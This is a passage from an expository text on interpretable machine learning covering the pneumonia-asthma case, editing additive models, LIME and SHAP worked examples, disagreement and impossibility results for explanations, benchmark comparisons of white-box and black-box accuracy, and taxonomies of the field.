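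The prediction was right for patients who got the usual care, but dangerous as a guide to who should get it. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the treatment that made the risk low. Test data couldn't have revealed this, because the test patients came from the same records, in which asthmatics had received the same intensive care. A model that had learned that asthma lowers risk would therefore score better on the test.

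The neural networks had presumably learned that asthma lowers risk too. The researchers knew several ways to fix this, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression for use on patients instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

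Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients, with a curve for each of 46 features and a heatmap for each of ten pairs of features. The model ranked patients slightly better than a random forest or boosted trees did, and its asthma graph showed the old pattern at once. It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care also explains these patterns. The heart-rate curve was flat in the middle because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently entered all such rates as zero, meaning normal.

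A black-box team could have found the asthma problem by switching asthma on and off in each patient's record and comparing the predictions, and it could have repeated this test for all 46 features. But a neural network can also combine three or four features at a time, and there are 15,180 possible sets of three alone. The additive model has only 56 terms, so a doctor can review the whole model by looking at each one, though the doctor still has to recognise which terms are wrong.

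### Editing a model

An additive model is easy to repair because each term contributes separately. For example, an invented patient might have log-odds of death of −2.2, or a 10% risk, with asthma contributing −0.3. If the developer sets the asthma term to zero, the log-odds become −1.9 and the risk 13%. If doctors think asthma should add 0.3 instead, the log-odds become −1.6 and the risk 17%. Neither edit changes any other term. Removing the feature and retraining is less predictable, because a related feature such as wheezing may pick up part of the same pattern.

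The doctors have to choose both edited numbers by judgement, because the records can't show how asthmatics would have fared at home. Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model suits a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before it can guide treatment.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line through it, force it to rise or fall, or delete the effect. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of people the edit affects. It records every change and the reason for it, and the user has to confirm all the edits before saving the model.

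Wang and colleagues used the tool on the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma, then edited the age curve, in which predicted risk dropped sharply after 100 to that of patients 30 years younger. They raised the curve there to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and of the 28 affected patients in the sample, two who had survived were now classed as high-risk. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, since women live longer.

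They also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor on the team wanted the predicted risk to rise steadily as breathing rate increased above the normal range. The doctor chose the smallest change that stopped the curve from falling, which kept a plateau at rates typical of bronchiolitis and asthma, conditions that seldom call for sepsis treatment. A data scientist working alone might well have used a straight line, which would have made the risk rise steadily but erased the plateau.

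Seven data scientists then tried the tool on a model of loan repayment. They all enjoyed using it, though they had volunteered through the online forum of a software library for such models. They disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five of the seven thought this plausible, because people without debts often have little experience of credit. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts. One participant worried about abuse, because "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want."

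That worry is reasonable, but black-box developers can also make a model behave the way they want. Several participants already did so by dropping features, or by training many versions until one showed the expected trends. An edit history at least records what someone changed and why.

### How LIME explains a prediction

The black-box team can't read its model, so it needs a post-hoc method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one called LIME, which works with any type of model. LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula minimizes

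sum over copies of: closeness × (black box's output − formula's output)²

with a limit on how many features it may use. Closeness makes copies that resemble the original count for more.

Take an invented black box with two yes-or-no features and an applicant who has both late payments and high debt. LIME can switch either feature off, which gives four versions. Let each change halve the closeness:

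| Late payments | High debt | Black box's risk | Closeness | LIME formula's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 1 | 76% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.5 | 29% |
| No | No | 10% | 0.25 | −8% |

The best-fitting formula starts at −8 points and adds 37 for late payments and 47 for high debt. The lender would tell the applicant that debt mattered most, followed by late payments.

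The impossible risk of −8% arises because LIME fits a straight-line formula to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the log-odds instead, but then the weights no longer correspond to changes in the probability.

The weights also depend on how quickly closeness falls with each change. If all four versions count equally, late payments get 30 points and debt 40. If each change cuts closeness to a tenth, they get 46 and 56, although the black box is the same. With 20 features there are over a million versions, so LIME has to pick some at random, which adds more variation. A practitioner interviewed by Hong and colleagues called LIME "highly volatile" because the results changed with the random seed and the choice of features.

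### How SHAP divides a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the table are equally common. The average risk is then 35%, and SHAP has to explain how it became 80% for this applicant. It reveals the features one at a time and averages over whatever is still unknown:

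- If late payments come first, the risk goes from 35% to 50%, the average of 20% and 80%. Revealing the debt then takes it to 80%. Late payments add 15 points and debt adds 30.
- If debt comes first, the risk goes from 35% to 55%, and then to 80%. Debt adds 20 points and late payments add 25.

SHAP averages over both orders, so late payments get 20 points and debt gets 25, which add up to the full 45-point difference. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains that only one way of dividing the prediction has this property along with two others, missingness and consistency. That uniqueness is much of SHAP's appeal. An exact calculation soon becomes too slow as features are added, so developers usually approximate it. The general-purpose version assumes features are independent, which they rarely are in credit records.

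LIME gave 37 and 47 points, and SHAP gave 20 and 25. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because LIME describes how the prediction changes near this applicant when a warning sign disappears, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. Neither shows the most important fact about the black box, which is that the two signs together raise the risk by far more than the sum of their separate effects. Late payments alone raise it from 10% to 20% and debt alone raises it to 30%, but together they raise it to 80%. An additive model with a heatmap for the pair would show this directly.

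### Can an explanation be faithful?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to its black box. If it were, it would equal the black box, and a lender could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the model's decision for one in ten.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they claimed only that LIME is faithful near the case in question. The disagreement is over whether partial faithfulness is enough. A statement such as "With a lower debt ratio, the model would have accepted you" can be exactly true without describing anything else the model does. So Rudin's argument doesn't rule out every useful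 explanation. It applies best to simple models that stand in for the black box and are presented as giving its reasons.

Such a stand-in can be misleading even when its predictions are right. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't show whether COMPAS uses race.

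### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly use post-hoc explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two methods disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

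Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so the methods tend to disagree most on models where people are least able to check the explanations.

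The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two of the six are the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. For the loan formula, the gradient of the log-odds is the weights, 0.8 for late payments and 1.2 for high debt, so debt ranks first. For an applicant with two late payments and high debt, multiplying by the values gives 1.6 and 1.2, so late payments rank first. The formula shows why both rankings are correct, but someone who sees only the two bar charts has to choose between them.

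In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners and researchers how they chose between explanation methods that disagreed. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes avoiding the choice by training the black box so that the methods agree about it, though methods that agree can still mislead.

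### The impossibility result

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know what to change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can't be relied on to answer this. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

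These properties sound harmless, but a small example shows the trouble. Two invented models use only the debt ratio, and a quarter of applicants are at each level:

| Debt ratio | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Risk, model B | 30% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 30% |

An applicant with a ratio of 30% has a risk of 20% in both models, 10 points below average. Because the models have only one feature, a complete method must give it −10 points in both. Yet paying off debt would lower the applicant's risk to 10% under model A and raise it to 30% under model B. The applicant can't tell from the −10 whether paying off debt would lower or raise their risk.

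Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen at any case and for any feature if the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. Suppose the lender has some rule for deciding from SHAP values whether more debt raises or lowers the risk. The rule has one probability of being right about the worst-case model in which debt raises the risk, and another for the worst-case model in which debt lowers it. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so by this measure the rule can't beat a coin toss, which has a probability of one half for each model.

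This result is about the worst case, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They then used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there, but every method was close to guessing on images. All of these methods recover the right answer for a linear model, but its coefficients already give that answer.

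They suggest testing the black box directly. To find out whether less debt would help an applicant, the lender can lower the debt ratio in the record and run the model again. One run is enough for a single applicant and a specific change, but broader questions can take many. In one of their examples, detecting with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs.

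### What post-hoc methods are good for

The best defence of these methods is that they have found real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on old newsgroup posts to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier got only 57% right. A version trained on cleaned data got 69% of those pages right, though it scored lower on the original test, at 89%.

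Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. Most people who saw LIME's explanations chose the better one, though they had no training in machine learning. In another experiment, similar volunteers marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

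Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a flawed classifier, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

An explanation that isn't faithful everywhere can still help a developer find faults. It only has to point to something suspicious, which the developer can then confirm by removing the header words and testing again. An applicant who receives a list of SHAP values can't run such a test. The evidence therefore supports using post-hoc methods to look for faults much more than using them to justify decisions to the people affected.

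Sometimes the developer has little choice but to use a black box. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, and that some high-stakes field might need a complete black box, though she hadn't encountered that need in medicine, criminal justice, energy or finance. The pneumonia researchers gave up nine percentage points on one of their datasets by rejecting the neural network, and worse predictions can also harm patients. If no readable model predicts nearly as well, a black box that people have tested and probed thoroughly may be safer.

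### After the model goes into use

Many practitioners interviewed by Hong and colleagues said that problems of interpretation appear after deployment. At banks, customers want to know why they were refused a loan, and loan sales staff can be even keener to find out, because they want to turn refusals into approvals. A white-box team can show them the applicant's value for each term in the formula that made the decision, whereas a black-box team has to run a separate explanation method and decide how much to trust it.

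Some problems remain at this stage even with a readable model. Hong and colleagues heard about faults in the surrounding software that could take days to trace, such as a change in the incoming data or settings copied from an earlier model. If the lender's data feed starts to record missing debts as zero, both the additive model and the boosted trees will go wrong, but the additive model's curves make it easier to work out which predictions the error has changed, and by how much.

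### What might a deployer have to show?

Under the assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, which is a guideline rather than a law, the black-box team would have to explain in writing why it did not use an interpretable model, list the models it considered, and assess how interpretable they were. It would also have to test how faithfully its explanations reflect the model, especially in cases where the model is wrong, and show that people with roughly the users' qualifications understand them. For expert users, it would also need a sanity check, such as retraining the model on randomly shuffled labels. If the explanations barely change, they probably have little to do with what the model learned. The white-box team has less to prove, but it must still document how it prepared the data. Lenders may also have to explain refusals to applicants under adverse action rules. Two of the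 data scientists in the study by Wang and colleagues removed odd patterns from their models for this reason, and one mentioned applicants who telephone and expect an immediate explanation.

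## What do the requirements cost in accuracy?

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s gave up some accuracy to get a model they could read, but the later additive model did slightly better than the black boxes. People who argue about how much accuracy a white box loses can cite either result.

### The trade-off and Rudin's denial

In theory, restricting a model can lower its best possible accuracy but never raise it, because restrictions can only remove information. A large enough neural network can reproduce the predictions of any points card, so the best possible network is at least as accurate as the best card. The dispute is over whether the loss is large enough to matter once both models are trained on real data.

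Rudin argues that when the data are a table of meaningful features and have been preprocessed well, interpretable models such as logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well as boosted trees and neural networks. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Many people believe they must, and she traces that belief to pictures such as a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, which places learning methods along a smooth curve from accurate to explainable. The chart wasn't based on an experiment, and its axes have no units.

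She also objects to how people test the claim. She considers it unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. Most comparisons also hold the dataset fixed, although an analyst who can read a model will often go back and improve the data.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The three-rule list for predicting re-arrest uses far less information than COMPAS. Rudin reports that the two have similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives on data from Broward County, Florida. Dressel and Farid found much the same in 2018 with a weighted sum of age and prior convictions, which was about 67% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

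Broward County's courts apparently gained no accuracy by using COMPAS, a secret score, instead of a rule list. This is weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The rule list also had an advantage, because CORELS learned it from the county's own records. Rudin's more relevant evidence is that standard machine learning methods do about as well as interpretable ones at predicting reoffending, across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

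### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO ran a competition with several universities and Google. Entrants received records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, with 23 features for each applicant, and had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

Rudin's team at Duke University entered a readable model instead, using the design described earlier for loan officers, in which several small models feed their results into a final one. In a 2019 essay with the historian Joanna Radin, Rudin reports that neural networks and classical statistical models differed by less than 1% in accuracy on these data, which is within sampling error. The team's model matched the best black box in accuracy.

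The data suited a readable model. The features were ready-made summaries of credit reports, and one was a risk score whose formula the entrants couldn't see. Some of the difficult modelling had therefore been done before the competition began, to produce a score that fails the first requirement for a white box.

### What the larger comparisons found

Two cases chosen by an advocate can show that an accuracy gap isn't inevitable, but not how often one appears. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables, in 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a strict trade-off would mean that more readable models are always less accurate. A few good additive models are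 enough to disprove that, even if they trail the best black box on average.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods but no black boxes, so their study can't measure the gap either. It does show how much accuracy a developer who has already decided on a white box loses by restricting the model further. On 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, the methods fell into a clear order, with explainable boosting machines first, then a group that included symbolic regression, and plain weighted sums last. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. A lender may therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an explainable boosting machine to predict whether borrowers will default, but it could lose much more if it makes the same choice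 when predicting the dollar amount of its losses.

TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 tables, includes both white and black boxes. It rates models as if they were chess players, counting each dataset as a match that the model with the lower error wins. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give the formula for the resulting Elo ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

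Elo ignores the size of a win, so TabArena also reports improvability, which is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's error, averaged over the datasets. In October, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reprinted the leaderboard in *TabAbax*, a report on their own model, which came 11th of 99 entries. The last column below converts improvability into the more familiar AUC, showing roughly what each model would score on a dataset where the best model's AUC is 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen one who repays.

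| Model | Elo | Improvability | AUC if the best is 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (a foundation model) | 1,957 | 4% | 0.895 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,389 | 17% | 0.880 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,220 | 21% | 0.873 |
| Random forest | 1,138 | 23% | 0.870 |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% | 0.847 |

All but the first are versions tuned separately for each dataset. By the Elo formula, the explainable boosting machine should beat CatBoost on about 14 of the 51 datasets and beat the random forest on about 31. When it loses to CatBoost, the difference is typically small (less than one point of AUC in the example), while the linear model loses much more.

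These figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost when a person must be able to understand the whole model. The benchmark tunes additive models for accuracy without checking whether the result has 10 curves or 200.

### Which data produce a gap?

White boxes seem to compare worse with black boxes on regression than on classification. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 98 classification and 44 regression datasets. According to its ratings, a tuned linear model should beat XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, at its default settings on about 38% of the classification datasets but only 18% of the regression ones. Additive models seem to have the same weakness. The explainable boosting machine led the white boxes on regression in the study by Billa and colleagues, but on TabArena's 13 regression datasets, no version of it ranked among the top 65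 entries or reached a rating of 1,195. Tuned CatBoost, a black box, reached 1,497.

Accuracy also depends on the shape of the pattern in the data. Billa and colleagues found that all their regression methods did about equally well when one feature was highly correlated with the outcome, but linear models fell behind when the relationship was curved. Having many features and few cases hurt explainable boosting machines and decision trees more than linear models and symbolic regression. Additive models do particularly poorly when the outcome depends on several features in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for their readability, though it considers them competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

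For images, the loss in accuracy depends on the concepts. The bird model with a concept bottleneck was about three points less accurate than an ordinary network, and some models with newer bottlenecks are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But some of that accuracy comes from leakage, so a model with a strict bottleneck would probably be less accurate.

### Foundation models have raised the standard

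When *TabArena* (2025) first appeared, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led its leaderboard. By October 2026, tabular foundation models held the top 19 places. A developer trains such a model once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. A lender, for example, can then give it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training.

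This is about as far from a white box as a model of tabular data can be. Each prediction depends on millions of weights and on every past borrower in the input, and there is no formula for the lender's own portfolio. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one well-known family of these models, says that researchers still understand very little about how the models compute their predictions.

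By the ratings above, the explainable boosting machine should beat Kumo-Tabular on fewer than one dataset in 51. CatBoost should beat Kumo-Tabular on only about two in 51, so most of the gap is between CatBoost and Kumo-Tabular, which are both black boxes. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model, and its advantage comes largely from what it learned before it saw the lender's data. A readable model could in principle benefit from that knowledge too, for example by learning from Kumo-Tabular's predictions, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much accuracy that would recover.

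Credit data provide a closer test. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, at 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the older methods at 0.750. In two further experiments they removed borrowers from large datasets to see how the models cope with less information:

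| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Large datasets, 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Large datasets, 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 750 borrowers, logistic regression is almost as accurate as boosted trees, presumably because there is too little data to learn a complicated pattern reliably. With far more data and plenty of defaults, it scores more than five points lower. When defaults become very rare, it scores higher than CatBoost. The foundation model has the best score in every row.

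Baesens and colleagues didn't test an additive model, so some of the five-point gap may come from using linear models rather than from requiring readable ones. They also replaced the features in the datasets with the most features with principal components, which would make even logistic regression hard to read.

Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately, which matters to banks. Its average predicted rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average. For a lender with 10,000 loans, that is about 140 unexpected defaults. Recalibration can correct such errors, so they are more a reason to check a foundation model's probabilities than to reject the model.

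### Why a simple accurate model might exist

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, 2022) gives a general reason to expect small gaps in accuracy. The Rashomon set consists of the models in a class whose error is within a small margin of the best one's. If this set is a large share of the class, and the class contains many simple models, some of the simple ones are probably in the set.

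In the easiest version, the simple models are scattered at random through the class. If a share r of all models is in the Rashomon set and there are S simple models, then

chance that at least one simple model is in the set = 1 − (1 − r)^S

With 5,000 simple models, the chance is 99.3% if the share is one in a thousand, but only 0.5% if it is one in a million, so the argument depends heavily on the size of the set.

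Noise tends to make the set larger. Suppose some true rule separates good borrowers from bad ones, but bad luck or good luck reverses the outcome for a share ρ of them, whatever their features. A model that disagrees with the true rule on a share d of borrowers then has an error of

ρ(1 − d) + (1 − ρ)d = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)d

Without noise, a model whose accuracy is within five points of the best can disagree with the true rule on at most 5% of borrowers. If chance reverses 30% of outcomes, it can disagree on 12.5%, and if chance reverses 40%, on 25%. Noise therefore brings many more models within five points of the best, including cruder ones. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin, Parr and Harry Chen add that analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler classes of model, because complicated models fit the noise. Good models then make up a larger share of the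 simpler class.

Much of the evidence fits this argument. Simple models do well at predicting re-arrest and loan default, where luck plays a large part. Whether a photograph shows a sparrow has almost nothing to do with luck, so this argument is no reason to expect a simple model to succeed at that task.

But the assumption of random scattering often fails. For the borrowers whose instalments don't match their income, every weighted sum of the two features is useless, no matter how many there are. Semenova and her co-authors also prove a version that instead requires every complicated model to have a simple one close to it, but weighted sums don't meet that condition here either. A small tree works, so the developer still has to choose the right kind of simple model.

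Another limit is that the set contains models close to the best in a particular class. A simple model can be nearly as good as the best boosted trees and still trail a foundation model outside the class by several points. This may explain why credit data show a gap despite being very noisy.

Even where a simple model exists, it can be very hard to find, and it may not make sense to its users. It is also hard to measure in advance how large the Rashomon set of a large model class is. Semenova and her co-authors suggest that if several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, the set may be large, and it is worth looking for a simpler model.

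### Costs and gains outside the accuracy figures

White boxes require more expert work, and sometimes more computing, neither of which a leaderboard measures. Someone who knows the field has to decide what a readable model should look like, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build one. Concept bottlenecks need an expert's label for every concept. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT, which searches for optimal trees, took about a hundred times as long as greedy training and produced smaller trees of about the same accuracy. Cheng and colleagues, however, used roughly 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train their foundation model. The developer does that training once, whereas each lender has to run its own tree search.

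Vendors could also lose revenue, because a company would find it hard to keep charging for every prediction if customers could work out the score from three published rules. Rudin regards this as a major obstacle that only policy can remove.

The main gain is that people find faults, as the doctors did with asthma, and can use what they learn to improve the data. Rudin argues that this can reverse the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. In the New York power-grid project, after the team read their models and reworked the data, the most accurate models they found were sparse.

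That is only one project, and no rival team started with black boxes for comparison. A team could also get the benefit of reading a model by using a readable one to clean the data and then training a black box on the result. So the gain is a strong argument for building a white box at some stage, but a weaker one for using it to make the decisions.

### Deciding a single case

A lender has one dataset, and the average over 51 others can only suggest how well a model will do on it. A model can also have the best average without being the best choice for any dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues calculated that a model that came sixth on every TabArena dataset could top the Elo table. On individual datasets, they found that nine of the 27 models were each the only one to reach the best performance at least once. None of the nine was linear or additive, so accuracy alone never required a white box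 on this benchmark. But on nine datasets, none of the newer models improved on older baselines.

Benchmarks also fix the features in advance, so they leave out feature design, where a white-box team expects to gain the most. They are more useful for choosing which models to try than for measuring how much accuracy is lost by using a white box. Foundation models are particularly convenient for a first comparison because they need no tuning. A lender can run one on its own records to estimate how much accuracy is achievable, then see how close an additive model or a points card comes. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes, and proposes requiring organisations that introduce one to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

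The lender needs enough test cases to tell a real difference in accuracy from chance. If a model is right about 75% of 1,000 test borrowers, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points either way. Testing both models on the same borrowers makes the comparison more precise, but a one-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

The difference in accuracy is also easier to judge in terms of money or deaths. Suppose the additive model lets through 52 defaults per 1,000 approved loans and the foundation model 49, and each default costs $8,000. The readable model then costs the lender an extra $24 per loan, which the lender can compare with what it would spend on testing explanations and handling disputed refusals. If the three extra cases per 1,000 were hospital deaths instead, doctors would need good reason to think that reading the model would prevent at least three deaths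 per 1,000.

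## How do the requirements organise research on interpretable machine learning?

Researchers use lists of requirements to classify methods as well as to design models. They assess each method against every requirement and group methods with similar results. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys of the field for *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* and found many different classification schemes.

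The schemes disagree partly because they sort different things. The table shows where five of them put a sparse decision tree, SHAP (which divides one prediction among the features) and a concept bottleneck:

| Scheme | What it sorts | Sparse tree | SHAP | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Kinds of interpretability | Transparent, if short enough | Post-hoc | Partly transparent |
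| Guidotti and colleagues | Problems to solve | Designing a transparent box, or explaining a black one | Explaining a black box | Designing a transparent box |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Properties of methods | Inherently transparent | Post-hoc | Self-explaining |
| Rudin, Chen and colleagues | Open technical problems | Challenge 1 | Left out | Challenge 5 |
| Barbiero and colleagues | Built-in guarantees | None of three symmetries | None of three symmetries | Two of three symmetries |

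Lipton wrote before SHAP existed, and both Lipton and Guidotti wrote before the concept bottleneck models of 2020, so some of these placements are inferred from the papers' definitions rather than stated in them.

### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

Lipton separates methods that show how a model works from methods that extract other useful information from it, but warns that the division isn't absolute. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, people can follow the step from concepts to prediction but not the step from pixels to concepts.

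The division affects what evidence a researcher needs to provide. Lipton holds that a researcher who claims that a model is transparent can show this directly, while one who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that it achieves it.

The three levels of transparency classify models more finely, but they don't produce a single ranking. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognise, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to be nearly as accurate. Lipton concludes that choosing between the two often means trading decomposability against algorithmic transparency.

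Billa and colleagues used the three levels to label the methods in their benchmark. They call decision trees and symbolic regression simulatable, linear and additive models decomposable, and nearest neighbour and naive Bayes algorithmically transparent. Each method gets only its main label, which can mislead. For example, a logistic regression with three features is easier to simulate than a decision tree with six levels of questions and 64 leaves, which the benchmark allowed. Lipton applied algorithmic transparency to the training procedure, but Billa and colleagues apply it to any model whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny, and a neural network with public weights could arguably pass that test. Billa and colleagues don't try to score interpretability, because researchers have no generally accepted measure of it.

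### Designing a transparent box or explaining a black one

Guidotti and colleagues sort problems by what the researcher starts with. In transparent box design, the researcher has only a dataset and must produce a model that people can understand. In the other three problems a black box already exists, and the researcher wants to do one of the following:

- imitate the whole black box with an understandable model
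- explain a single prediction
- inspect some aspect of its behaviour, for example with a graph of how its predictions change as one input varies.

A decision tree can be a transparent box or an explanation of a black box, depending on what it is trained on. A lender who trains a tree on past borrowers' actual repayments is designing a transparent box. If the lender trains it on a neural network's predictions instead, the tree is an explanation of the network, and the lender has to check how well the tree imitates the network as well as how well it predicts default.

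Guidotti and colleagues then subdivide the methods by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data, so someone who has a neural network for images and wants rules can look up that combination. The scheme also exposes gaps in the research. In 2018 they knew of no work on interpreting models for data other than tables, images and text. They also found too little material on whether the analyst may query the black box at will and whether the analyst knows all of its features.

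Schwalbe and Finzel follow the steps of building an explanation system. The developer defines the task and the model, chooses the properties of the explanation, and then picks measures of its quality. Schwalbe and Finzel place two kinds of model between inherently transparent models and those that need post-hoc methods. Blended models are partly transparent, and self-explaining models produce an explanation along with the prediction. The bottleneck in their list is closely related to the concept bottleneck, and its developers fit it into an already trained network.

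This merged scheme carries over some confusion from its sources. It classes decision trees as inherently transparent but lists C4.5, a standard algorithm for training them, as a post-hoc method because people also use it to imitate black boxes. It also uses "white-box" in a second sense, for explanation methods that need access to a model's internals, so a heatmap calculated from a neural network's gradients is a white-box explanation of a black-box model.

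### Ten challenges

Rudin, Chen and colleagues say they don't want to write "yet another dull taxonomy". They consider a complete list of interpretability measures as futile as a complete list of performance measures, since every field needs its own. Instead they set out ten technical challenges:

1. Find the best sparse trees, rule lists and rule sets.
2. Find the best scoring systems.
3. Constrain additive models so that they are sparser and easier to read.
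4. Predict by comparing new cases, or parts of them, with known ones.
5. Make each unit of a neural network carry one concept that people have chosen.
6. Do the same with concepts that nobody has specified in advance.
7. Reduce data to a few dimensions so that people can plot it.
8. Build in the laws of physics or known causes.
9. Explore the Rashomon set.
10. Make reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, interpretable.

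The list leaves out SHAP and LIME because a model that already shows which features it uses, and how, doesn't need them. The list therefore covers only white-box research.

Organising research around problems, rather than in a taxonomy, lets researchers measure progress. In 2021, Rudin, Chen and colleagues hoped for algorithms that would find optimal trees as fast as greedy methods find ordinary ones and handle numerical features efficiently. SPLIT has since made progress on the first goal and ArborEnum on the second.

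The fifth challenge turns a vague demand, that each part of a network should mean something, into a condition. All the information about a concept in a layer must pass through a single unit:

signal about the concept in its unit = signal about the concept in the whole layer

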